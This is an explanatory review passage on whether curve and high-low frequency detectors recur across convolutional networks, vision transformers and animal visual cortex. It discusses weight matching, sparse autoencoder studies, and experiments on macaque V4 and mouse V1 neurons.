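The method typically found around 50 shared concepts for a set of images, including objects, object parts, colours, shading and contours. This is good evidence that some shared features don't require class labels. It is weaker evidence about curve detectors, since a neuron that responds to outlines in general would also count as a contour neuron. A neuron can also be among the five best matches without being highly correlated, and the method misses any feature that the generator lacks.

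The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison of networks trained with and without labels. The comparison found that their intermediate layers were "strikingly similar", while their final layers diverged. This fits the idea that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors don't depend on labels. However, two layers can be similar overall without having similar neurons, because the same information can be mixed differently across the neurons in each layer.

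Networks trained to resist adversarial examples would be another useful test, since tiny changes to an arc can greatly change a curve neuron's response. The Circuits researchers asked whether combing persists in such networks but did not answer the question.

### Comparing the weights themselves

Similar activations could come from different circuits, so testing the third claim requires comparing weights. This is difficult because neurons have no fixed order, so neuron 12 in one network might do the same job as neuron 85 in another.

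*Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey of ways to combine networks, describes two solutions for networks of the same design. Activation matching reorders one network's neurons so that their responses are as close as possible to the other's. Weight matching looks only at the weights. For one layer, it chooses the orders $\pi$ and $\rho$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} W^A_{ij}\,W^B_{\pi(i)\rho(j)}$$

where $\pi$ reorders the layer's own neurons and $\rho$ reorders its inputs. If two networks contained identical circuits in different places, the right reordering would make their weights coincide.

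Researchers can test an alignment between two networks' neurons by gradually changing one network's weights into the other's and measuring how much the error rises along the way. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), weight matching worked as well as activation matching for wide, fully trained networks, but it failed for pruned and partly trained ones even when a good alignment existed. Weight matching depended mainly on large weights, which are also the weights researchers have interpreted in the curve circuit. Its success with wide networks suggests that their large weights are arranged similarly, but not that every neuron has an exact counterpart.

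Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the weights of different networks without matching individual neurons. They first examined the spatial patterns in the filters of VGG-type networks. In layers after the first, a small set of smooth patterns accounted for most of the variation, whatever the filter size. The same set appeared in networks trained on different image datasets and even in one trained with random labels.

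If nearly all filters consist of a few smooth patterns, many neurons probably have weights that shift gradually from positive on one side to negative on the other, including neurons that have nothing to do with texture. Finding this layout in the high-low frequency detectors of four networks is therefore less remarkable than finding that the detectors in all four use it to combine high-frequency and low-frequency inputs.

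Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial patterns and let the networks learn only how to combine channels. To compare two networks, they found the rotation $A$ that best mapped the first network's activations $\phi(x)$ onto the second's, $\phi'(x)\approx A\phi(x)$. A neuron with weights $w$ in the next layer of the first network then corresponds to one with weights $Aw$ in the second, since both give the same output. They compared the main directions in which each layer's weights varied. These directions describe the neurons as a group but don't identify any particular neuron.

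Networks trained on different photographs, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap, had similar channel weights over many layers. The similarity faded towards the output, where the weights have to suit the particular classes. This supports the idea that similar circuits form in such networks, but it doesn't test the curve circuit directly. The networks processed images of only 32×32 pixels, too small for the 60-pixel radius that mixed3b's curve neurons prefer. Their spatial patterns were also fixed, which left them less freedom to learn grids that trace an arc.

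### Why the same features might form again

One explanation is that photographs everywhere have similar statistics, with edges, round objects and blurred backgrounds, so any network that learns from them may find the same features useful. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) supports part of this explanation with theory and experiments that trace convolutional networks' sensitivity to different frequencies back to natural images, in which low and middle frequencies are the strongest. But this finding concerns a network's overall sensitivity, and a high-low frequency detector also has to compare two places in an image.

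Convolution could also contribute, because small filters make a network build large shapes from small ones. But it doesn't explain why curve neurons come in many orientations, since ordinary convolution shares weights across positions, not rotations.

The third possibility is the training task. A network trained to name objects needs to find their outlines, and both kinds of detector help with that.

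Guth and Ménard's experiment with random labels helps to separate these explanations. They kept the images and network design the same but replaced the true labels with random ones. Two networks trained on different random labels developed similar channel weights in the first five layers. A network trained on random labels was much less similar to one trained on true labels, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 is roughly the most you could expect. So what a network learns depends on the task as well as on photographs and convolution.

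The exact classes don't seem to matter, since disjoint sets of real classes gave similar weights. Training without labels also seems to produce similar intermediate layers. Perhaps many tasks that require recognising what is in the picture lead to the same early features, while memorising arbitrary labels doesn't. However, Guth and Ménard didn't look for particular features, so both kinds of network might have learned curve detectors.

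*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does not establish why different models converge, but considers a shared visual world a plausible reason. It also found that further training to match people's judgments of similarity made eight of nine models more like other models. This too suggests that the training goal affects which features networks share.

Most existing comparisons change too little to separate the explanations. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have different designs, but both use convolution and learned to classify photographs. Even Places365 replaces one classification task on photographs with another. The following comparisons would each test something different:

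| Change | Kept the same | What it would mean if the detectors still formed |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Images, task, design | They aren't an accident of one training run |
| True labels to random labels | Images, design | They don't require a meaningful task |
| Photographs to artificial images | Type of task, design | They don't depend on the statistics of photographs |
| Convolution to another design | Images, task | They don't depend on convolution |

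The third change would be especially informative. You could render scenes twice, once with everything in focus and once with the background blurred as a camera would, and train the same architecture on each set. If high-low frequency detectors mainly use differences in camera focus, they should be rarer or weaker in the network trained on the fully focused scenes. For curve detectors, you could render scenes containing only straight-edged objects. Each version would need several training runs, and you would test every neuron in the relevant layers with drawn stimuli. Running the same tests on an untrained network would show how many neurons pass by chance.

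## Curve and frequency features in vision transformers

A vision transformer can learn the same task as InceptionV1 from the same photographs, with hardly any convolution. Finding curve detectors in a transformer would therefore be stronger evidence for universality than finding them in another convolutional network.

### Patches, attention and the residual stream

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224×224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, in a 14×14 grid. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same set of weights to produce a list of numbers called a token, then adds numbers that mark the patch's position.

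Each layer then updates the tokens in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, one attention head changes token $x_i$ as follows:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\geq 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The matrix $V$ is the same for every token. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on what the tokens contain, so a patch may take most of its information from its neighbour in one image and from the opposite corner in another. A layer has several heads and adds their results together.

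A transformer layer adds its result to each token's vector instead of replacing the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A feature from an early layer can stay in the stream unchanged until a much later layer uses it.

Two convolutional networks might both learn curve detectors only because their small filters force them to build large shapes from small ones. A transformer does not have this restriction, because its first layer can combine distant patches.

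Vision transformers still use some convolution, because applying the same weights to every patch is equivalent to sliding a 16-pixel filter across the image in steps of 16 pixels. They are also trained on the same photographs as convolutional networks. Curve detectors in a transformer would be evidence against the explanation that small filters produce them, but would fit the idea that any network trained on photographs learns to detect curves.

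### Features in place of neurons

The most detailed evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three transformers, layer by layer. One had learned from class labels, CLIP from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images alone. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all, which implies 11 layers per model.

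They used autoencoders because single neurons in transformers tend to respond to even more unrelated things than those in convolutional networks. To check that features were easier to interpret, they rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer, although features in the middle layers were harder to understand than early or late ones.

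The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are mostly single neurons, while those in the transformer are directions in the residual stream. The study therefore tests whether the same features recur, not whether any single neuron in a transformer detects curves. An autoencoder may also split a continuous range of orientations into separate features, as one may have done in InceptionV1.

The labels don't show how common curve features are. The "line" category includes both straight and curved lines. The 200 labelled features are also only a sample, and feature numbers in some later layers go above 3,000.

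### Tuning curves for the transformer's curve features

Kim and colleagues found curve features in the second layer of the transformer trained with labels, and made radial tuning curves for them like those for InceptionV1. They used images with a curve in every patch and plotted only the strongest response at each angle. If $f(\theta,\kappa,p)$ is the activation in patch $p$ for curves of angle $\theta$ and curvature $\kappa$, the plotted value is

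$$T(\theta)=\max_{\kappa}\,\max_{p}\,f(\theta,\kappa,p)$$

Each feature responded consistently to a particular angle, and together the features covered all angles. This is good evidence that the layer can distinguish curves by orientation without the small sliding filters of a convolutional network.

Kim and colleagues also describe the result as a form of rotational equivariance. This requires the features to cover every angle, and a rotated curve to excite the next feature as strongly as the original excited the first. The text does not give the number of curve features, so it is hard to say whether the transformer divides orientation more finely than the ten neurons of mixed3b.

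Taking the maximum over patches hides whether a response depends on position. A feature with an activation of 10 for a curve at 90 degrees in any patch has the same value on the plot as a feature that reaches 10 in only one of the 196 patches and is zero in the others.

Position matters more in vision transformers than in InceptionV1, where a neuron applies the same function at every position in the image. Kim and colleagues found other early features that fire mainly in particular rows, columns or patches. A curve feature could also depend on position, and its tuning curve wouldn't show that dependence.

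When a drawing has a curve at the same angle in every patch, it is also a regular texture, and attention can pass information between the patches. The InceptionV1 experiments used drawings of single arcs, which make it easier to tell a response to a curve from a response to a pattern.

The curves in this test are also much smaller than those that mixed3b's neurons prefer. An arc of radius $r$ that spans a patch 16 pixels wide rises above a straight line by

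$$h=r-\sqrt{r^2-8^2}$$

For a radius of 60 pixels, which mixed3b's curve neurons prefer, $h$ is about half a pixel, so the arc looks straight within the patch. For a radius of 10 pixels, $h$ is 4 pixels, and a curve has to be about this tight to bend visibly inside one patch. The transformer's features are therefore closer to the tiny curves of conv2d2 than to 3b:379. Later layers have features for larger round shapes. When the model recognises a Granny Smith apple, for instance, features for roundness appear by layer 6 of its circuit.

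Kim and colleagues gave one example of a circuit that builds a curve feature in CLIP and one in DINOv2. They made no tuning curves for either model.

### A corner that crosses a patch boundary

The way an image is divided into patches can affect what a transformer detects. For example, feature L0#5, in the first layer studied, responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up well with the patch grid, but not when a patch boundary splits it.

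This could happen often. Suppose the feature needs an area of 8×8 pixels around the corner to lie within one 16-pixel patch. If corners are equally likely to appear anywhere, the share that fit is

$$\left(\frac{16-8+1}{16}\right)^2\approx 32\%$$

The feature would miss about two thirds of the corners.

InceptionV1 has a milder version of this problem. Its first layer also skips positions, but its filters overlap, so a corner that fits badly at one position usually fits better at the next. The transformer's patches don't overlap, so it can reunite the two halves of a split corner only through attention. Kim and colleagues conclude that early transformer layers represent images more patch by patch than early layers of convolutional networks do.

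The tuning curves avoid this problem because each drawn curve belongs to one patch. A stricter test would put one curve on a blank background and move it one pixel at a time through all 256 positions relative to the grid. Plotting the average and lowest responses alongside the highest would show whether the feature detects curves in general or only curves that fit a patch.

### How lines combine into curves

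Kim and colleagues traced the circuit for L3#801, a feature that responds to arches. In the earliest layer, colour-contrast features contribute to a line feature, L1#299. Line features then contribute to a curve feature, L2#579, and lines and curves together contribute to L3#801. InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons in much the same order. (The labels start at L0, so the "second layer" with the tuning curves could be either L1 or L2.)

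To find the circuit, the researchers estimated how much each earlier feature $u$ affects the final feature $m$ through an intermediate feature $d$:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose a line feature has an activation of 6 and a median of 1. If each unit of the line feature raises a curve feature by 0.4, and each unit of the curve feature raises L3#801 by 0.5, the connection has an importance of 0.5 × 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 1.

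The researchers averaged each feature over all the patches. This keeps the diagram small but discards the spatial arrangement of the inputs, which was the best evidence in InceptionV1. The transformer's diagram shows that line features contribute to the arch feature, but not where the lines have to be. A feature that responded to the same lines in jumbled positions could have an identical diagram.

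The estimates also rely on gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The researchers corrected for this and tested circuits for class predictions on 1,500 photographs. In the transformer trained with labels, removing a circuit's features from one layer weakened its later features. The average score was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features, so the connections in these circuits are at least partly causal. The researchers didn't report this score for the curve circuits.

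Later layers seem to use the curve features too. In the circuit for a street sign, the lettering first activates a feature for stripes, then one for diagonal lines, then one for combinations of curves. Features for letters and numerals appear from the next layer on. Similarly, InceptionV1's circle neurons take input from curve detectors.

### Frequency and blur

The evidence for high-low frequency detectors in transformers is weaker. Kim and colleagues list "low-frequency textures" among the features that transformers share with convolutional networks. A coarse-texture feature could be an input to a high-low frequency detector, as the coarse-texture neurons in conv2d2 are, but it doesn't compare the two sides of a boundary.

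A study of DINOv2 found a closer match. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on the tokens that DINOv2 outputs. They wanted to know which features help to estimate how far away things are. A simple linear model can predict depth from DINOv2's tokens, so they scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by its effect on that prediction:

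$$\text{importance}_i=\mathbb{E}[z_i]\;(d_i\cdot w)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction and $w$ contains the weights of the linear model. The researchers then filtered photographs to remove some depth cues and keep others. For example, one filter blurred away shadows and another kept mainly the fine detail. They recorded how the most important features responded.

Many of the features fell into three clusters. Features in one cluster responded to perspective lines, those in another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and those in the third to abrupt changes in detail or texture. Fel and colleagues called these "local frequency transitions", linked them to high-low frequency detectors, and compared them to features found earlier for bokeh, the soft blur of an out-of-focus background.

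It makes sense for such features to help with depth, since a change from sharp to blurred often means one surface is further away than another. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, so class labels don't seem necessary for this kind of feature either.

But the match with high-low frequency detectors is unproven. Filtering a photograph can show that a feature depends on changes in texture, but not whether it needs the fine texture on a particular side. A feature that responds to a change in either direction would be more like 3b:345, the boundary neuron that combines opposite high-low frequency detectors. The features also come from the end of DINOv2, while the detectors in InceptionV1 appear early. You could settle the question by showing DINOv2 the drawings that researchers used for InceptionV1, with fine texture in one half and coarse texture in the other, and rotating them. You would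 also need to move the boundary between the textures relative to the patches.

DINOv2 has other blur features that clearly serve a different function, because they describe the photograph as a whole. Besides its patches, the model processes four extra tokens called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Hundreds of features fire only on registers, including some for motion blur and lighting, and some that appear sensitive to depth of field. These features could represent that a photograph has a blurred background, but not where the sharp object ends.

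Fel and colleagues also found that the 50 most important features for dividing an image into objects all fire along outlines. In InceptionV1, high-low frequency detectors help build such boundary detectors. The autoencoder for DINOv2 covers only one layer, so it can't show whether DINOv2's outline features are also built from high-low frequency detectors.

In DINOv2, the feature directions for vertical and horizontal lines are almost exact opposites. This fits the idea that the model represents line orientation as a loop, because a line looks the same after a half turn, which would put vertical and horizontal on opposite sides. A single pair is weak evidence for a loop, but testing the angles in between would be easy.

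### Matching features between models

All of these studies found features in one model at a time and then compared them with InceptionV1 by description. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) had already matched neurons between models directly, by looking for correlated activations after training. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one set of features to describe several models at once. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $E_i$ and its own directions $D_i$, but they all share the list of feature activations $z$:

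$$z=E_i(a_i),\qquad \hat a_j=D_j z\quad\text{for every model } j$$

Training encodes the activity $a_i$ of a randomly chosen model as $z$ and penalises errors in rebuilding the activity of all the models from $z$. A feature is most useful if it stands for something that every model represents.

The researchers applied the method to the final layers of three models: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learned from images and text, and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. One of the 6,144 features responds to curves in all three. When the researchers optimised an image for each model to activate this feature, all three images contained curves. DINOv2 responded more strongly to large curves than the other two models. The researchers didn't test the feature with curves at different orientations, so it isn't known whether it belongs to a family of curve detectors.

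The method also measures how widely the models share a feature. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's firings that come from model $i$, the score for three models is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\ln p_i$$

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, and $\ln 2/\ln 3\approx 0.63$ if it fires equally often in two and never in the third. The scores peaked at 1 and about 0.6, with more than 1,000 features in the peak at 1.

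A feature could score 1 by firing equally often in each model but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often all three models activated a feature on the same patch. On average, 27% of the firings in DINOv2 coincided with firings in both other models, compared with 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the transformer trained with labels. For roughly the 100 most important features, the share was 50–80%. They gave no separate figure for the curve feature.

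Because the training rewards shared features, it might produce some that no model would yield on its own. Only 23% to 38% of the shared features, depending on the model, closely matched a feature from an autoencoder trained on that model alone, although the features that most often fired together in all three models matched better. A curve feature in the shared set is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears independently in each model.

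Superposition could also hide similarities between models. Besides pairs of ResNet50 networks, Longon and colleagues compared two transformers that had the same design but different random starting weights. Autoencoder features matched better between the two transformers than neurons did, in both an intermediate and a deep layer. In ResNet50, this was true only in the deep layer. Comparing a transformer with InceptionV1 neuron by neuron would therefore probably underestimate what they share.

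However, Longon and colleagues used only the transformer's class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. Features for small curves or texture boundaries in particular patches might hardly affect this token. Longon and colleagues also didn't test for curve or frequency features, and they left comparisons between different designs to future work.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared transformers only with one another, but their method could include a convolutional network. You could train a shared autoencoder on the early layers of InceptionV1 and a transformer, after scaling their grids of positions to the same size. You could then test the shared features on drawn arcs and on textures with high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other, to see whether a feature prefers the same orientation in both networks. You would also need to train a separate autoencoder on each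 network, to check that any match didn't depend on training the features together.

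## Comparison with neurons in animal brains

Neuroscientists described cells that respond to curved outlines well before anyone found curve detectors in artificial neural networks. The best known are in V4, an area of the primate visual system that comes after the primary visual cortex (V1) and before the areas that represent whole objects. Many V1 cells respond to edges and stripes, much as Gabor filters do.

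### Curvature cells in the macaque

Pasupathy and Connor carried out the standard experiment in 2001, recording 109 V4 neurons in two macaques. *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4* (Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair, 2014) describes the procedure and re-analyses the data. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while a shape appeared for half a second inside the neuron's receptive field. The 51 shapes were closed outlines made of four to eight segments, and each segment had one of five curvatures. Most shapes appeared at eight orientations, giving about 360 images.

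Many neurons preferred a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the upper right. Pasupathy and Connor described this preference with the angular position and curvature (APC) model, which treats a shape as a list of points on its outline. Point $j$ has a curvature $c_j$, from −1 for a sharp dent to 1 for a sharp bulge, and an angle $a_j$ around the shape's centre. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, write the predicted response as

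$$R=k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_j-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_j-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

The neuron prefers curvature $\mu_c$ at angle $\mu_a$, and only the best-matching point on the outline counts.

For one V4 neuron, the best fit was $\mu_c=1$, $\sigma_c=0.39$, $\mu_a=180°$ and $\sigma_a=23°$, so it prefers a sharp point on the left. Rotating the shape by 45 degrees reduces the value for that point to $e^{-45^2/(2\times 23^2)}$, or about 15% of the maximum. Keeping the point on the left but blunting it to a curvature of 0.3 reduces the value to about 20% of the maximum.

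The APC model's predictions for this neuron had a correlation of 0.76 with its responses. The median for all 109 neurons was 0.48, so the model explained only about 23% of the variation in a typical neuron's responses. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but the model describes some V4 neurons much better than others.

### Could orientation explain the responses?

Oleskiw and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, the spectral receptive field model. This model predicts a neuron's response from how much of each orientation and spatial frequency an image contains, regardless of where they appear. If it predicted responses well, V4 neurons might not be detecting curvature.

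Rotating a shape by 180 degrees doesn't change its orientations or frequencies, so the spectral model predicts the same response to an arch and a bowl. In three example neurons, the correlation between responses to a shape before and after this rotation was 0.54, 0 and −0.39. A positive correlation isn't necessarily evidence for the model, because some neurons respond more to certain shapes at any angle. The researchers therefore compared half-turns with other rotations. For 68 of the 109 neurons, the correlations for half-turns weren't clearly different from those for other rotations. Simulated neurons that followed the spectral model had much higher correlations than the real ones.

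The spectral model also explained less of the variation than the curvature model, and it was especially poor for the neurons that the curvature model fitted best. But it suited a subset of V4 neurons that seem tuned to orientation.

The curve neurons of mixed3b would also contradict the spectral model, because they don't respond to the opposite curve. But they may differ from V4 neurons in how they respond to bulges and dents. A bulge on the left side of a solid shape has an edge like an opening bracket, and so does a dent on the right side. In the APC model, these are different features, with opposite curvatures at opposite angles. Filling in an outline has little effect on InceptionV1's curve neurons, so the same neuron would probably respond to both. Showing InceptionV1 the shapes used to test V4 neurons would be a good way to check this.

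### The V4 shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues showed 362 of the V4 shapes to AlexNet more than a year before the first Circuits article. They tested 22,096 units, which included one position from each channel in the convolutional layers. About 13% didn't respond to any of the shapes, and another 7% responded to only one. They excluded units whose responses were either more sparse or less sparse than those of the V4 neurons.

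The APC model fitted many of the remaining units about as well as it fitted V4 neurons. From the second layer onwards, the median fit was somewhat better than in V4, but correcting the V4 data for noise reversed the difference. Two controls suggest that the model wouldn't fit just any responses this well. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the correlation with the model fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. In an untrained network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none fitted as well as the best units in the trained network.

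V4 neurons also keep much the same preferences when a shape moves within their receptive field. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left, with a correlation of 0.78 between the model and its responses. But when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, it preferred different shapes, even though its overall response was still 87% of the maximum. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had a median invariance to position close to or above that of V4.

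Convolution doesn't guarantee this invariance, because a unit at one position can still change its preferences as the shape moves. Invariance was much lower in the untrained network, which has the same architecture.

AlexNet's closest match to a V4 curvature cell was the unit that scored best on both measures, with a fit of 0.77 and an invariance of 0.91. The best V4 scores were 0.80 and 0.97, though they came from different neurons in different experiments. The AlexNet unit was in the second-to-last layer, so it was not an early curve detector. The photographs that excited it most showed starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears.

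Photographs also changed the interpretation of unit 113 by showing that it responded to lines at one orientation, whether or not they were part of an object's outline. Units in the third to fifth layers more often responded to part of an outline. One responded most strongly to the upward points of wolf ears and steeples. Pospisil and colleagues consider such units the best available models of V4 curvature cells among models that work directly on images. They did not report the overall share of units that were V4-like, but told the journal's reviewers that only a minority met all their criteria.

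### How surprising is a match?

The reviewers were not sure that the result was informative. They wrote that "it seems like this study has to work out the way that it did", since evolution had adapted the brain, and training had adapted the network, to natural images, in which outlines matter. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the macaques grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They added that if the network had lacked some property of V4, people could have called that unsurprising too, because brains and networks are so different.

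This is a fair reply to the charge that the result was obvious, but it doesn't settle what the match means. The stimuli varied mainly in the curvature of their outlines, so any consistent preference among them could be mistaken for a preference for curvature. Testing unit 113 on 50,000 photographs exposed this mistake, but researchers can't show a monkey that many while recording from a single neuron in an ordinary session. Pospisil and colleagues themselves ask whether some V4 neurons that seem to encode curvature also depend on texture or colour.

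They also searched thousands of AlexNet units for the one that best predicted each V4 neuron's responses. On average, the selected units did no better than the APC model, which has five parameters. The APC model was better for 56 neurons and an AlexNet unit for 53, and the difference was significant for only 21.

Researchers have found broader similarities by predicting each neuron's responses from many network features together. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 convolutional networks trained on different tasks. Features from networks trained to classify images best predicted V4 responses to natural images, while the training task mattered less for predicting V1 responses. This supports the idea that learning to recognise objects produces V4-like features, but it is not evidence that any one of those features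 is a curve detector.

### A prediction about texture boundaries

Biologists already knew about curvature cells, so finding curve detectors in networks could not test whether networks predict anything new about brains. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test, which was to find a feature in a network first and then look for it in animals. They wrote that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Entezari and Bair had already made a similar prediction from their AlexNet units.

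The closest result so far comes from mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of V1 neurons while awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet. They trained small convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's responses. The models covered 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, and the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71 after correction for noise.

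For each neuron they studied further, the researchers used the model to find the most exciting image. They then generated 20 images, as different from one another as possible, that each kept at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image.

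Many neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a particular pattern in a fixed position, and the other responded to any crop from a larger texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built images that combined a fixed part with a texture part. In living animals, these images produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images that used texture throughout produced only 31%.

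The part that accepted different crops usually preferred finer patterns. This was true of about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers then took photographs of birds and replaced both the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and orientations. They used the models to find the crop that each neuron preferred:

| What the preferred crop contained | Share of neurons |
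|---|---|
| A boundary between different frequencies only | 39.2% |
| A boundary between different orientations only | 21.6% |
| A boundary with both differences | 38.3% |
| No boundary | 0.9% |

Simulated V1 cells of the classic kinds mostly preferred a single striped pattern, so the method doesn't automatically favour boundaries.

### How close are the mouse neurons to the artificial detectors?

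Ding and colleagues say that bipartite neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. Both contrast fine texture with a coarser pattern, and both could help to find the edges of objects. The discovery also wasn't the result of searching for this particular feature. Ding (2022), in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, presented earlier work from the same project as a general search for what neurons respond to and what changes they tolerate. ("Inception loop" is the name of the recording and modelling method, which doesn't use InceptionV1.)

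The resemblance is weakest on the coarse side. In InceptionV1, this side responds to coarse texture in general, at any angle. In the mouse, it responds to one particular pattern, and replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%. A mouse neuron could therefore be detecting a specific shape next to a texture, with the difference in frequency as a common side effect.

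The preference for different frequencies was also weak in photographs. The predicted response had a median correlation of only 0.09 with finer detail in the texture part and −0.14 with finer detail in the fixed part. The striped images gave a much clearer result, but the researchers had designed them to vary in frequency and orientation. Recordings from living mice confirmed the two-part structure, but the researchers ran these boundary tests only on the models, so the link to frequency boundaries depends on how well a small convolutional network reproduces the neurons' responses.

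Ding and colleagues didn't rotate a frequency boundary to test whether the mouse neurons, like high-low frequency detectors, cover all 360 degrees. Scores for bipartite invariance varied continuously, and most V1 neurons fell between the two kinds of simulated cell, so the bipartite neurons weren't a clearly separate type.

The prediction has therefore partly succeeded. Mouse V1 has neurons that seem to combine fine texture with a coarser pattern next to it, but nobody has shown that they detect the change in frequency itself. The finding also may not hold in primates. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report that the images that most excite mouse V1 neurons have complex structures, unlike the Gabor-like patterns typical of primate V1.

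The mouse result still helps explain why such features form. These mice never learned to classify the objects in ImageNet, so neurons of this kind can form without a classification task. The mice also didn't grow up looking at photographs, so blurred backgrounds in photographs are less likely to be the only reason for these features.

### Similar responses from different circuits

Even a perfect match in responses wouldn't show that a brain and a network use similar circuits, just as it wouldn't for two artificial networks. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compared two models of V4 that work differently. HMAX combines orientation detectors directly into shape detectors, while the other model computes the direction of curvature as an intermediate step. Their median correlations were 0.72 and 0.71 on the training data, and 0.57 and 0.60 on other data. These scores barely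 distinguish the models. Position was more informative, because HMAX's shape detectors ignore where a shape is within the receptive field, whereas V4 cells are sensitive to it.

Researchers could read the circuit in InceptionV1 from the weights. The nearest equivalent for the mouse is MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings of neurons with an electron-microscope map of their connections. Ding and colleagues used it to study 19 neurons and the 570 neurons they sent signals to. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in their preferred images than the sending ones. On the study's diversity scale, the average increase from sending to receiving neuron was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs.

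This small difference suggests that mouse V1 builds up invariance in steps, as many convolutional networks do. It doesn't show whether bipartite neurons share two groups of inputs, as high-low frequency detectors do. To find out, researchers would have to trace the inputs to many bipartite neurons with different orientations and test what those inputs respond to.
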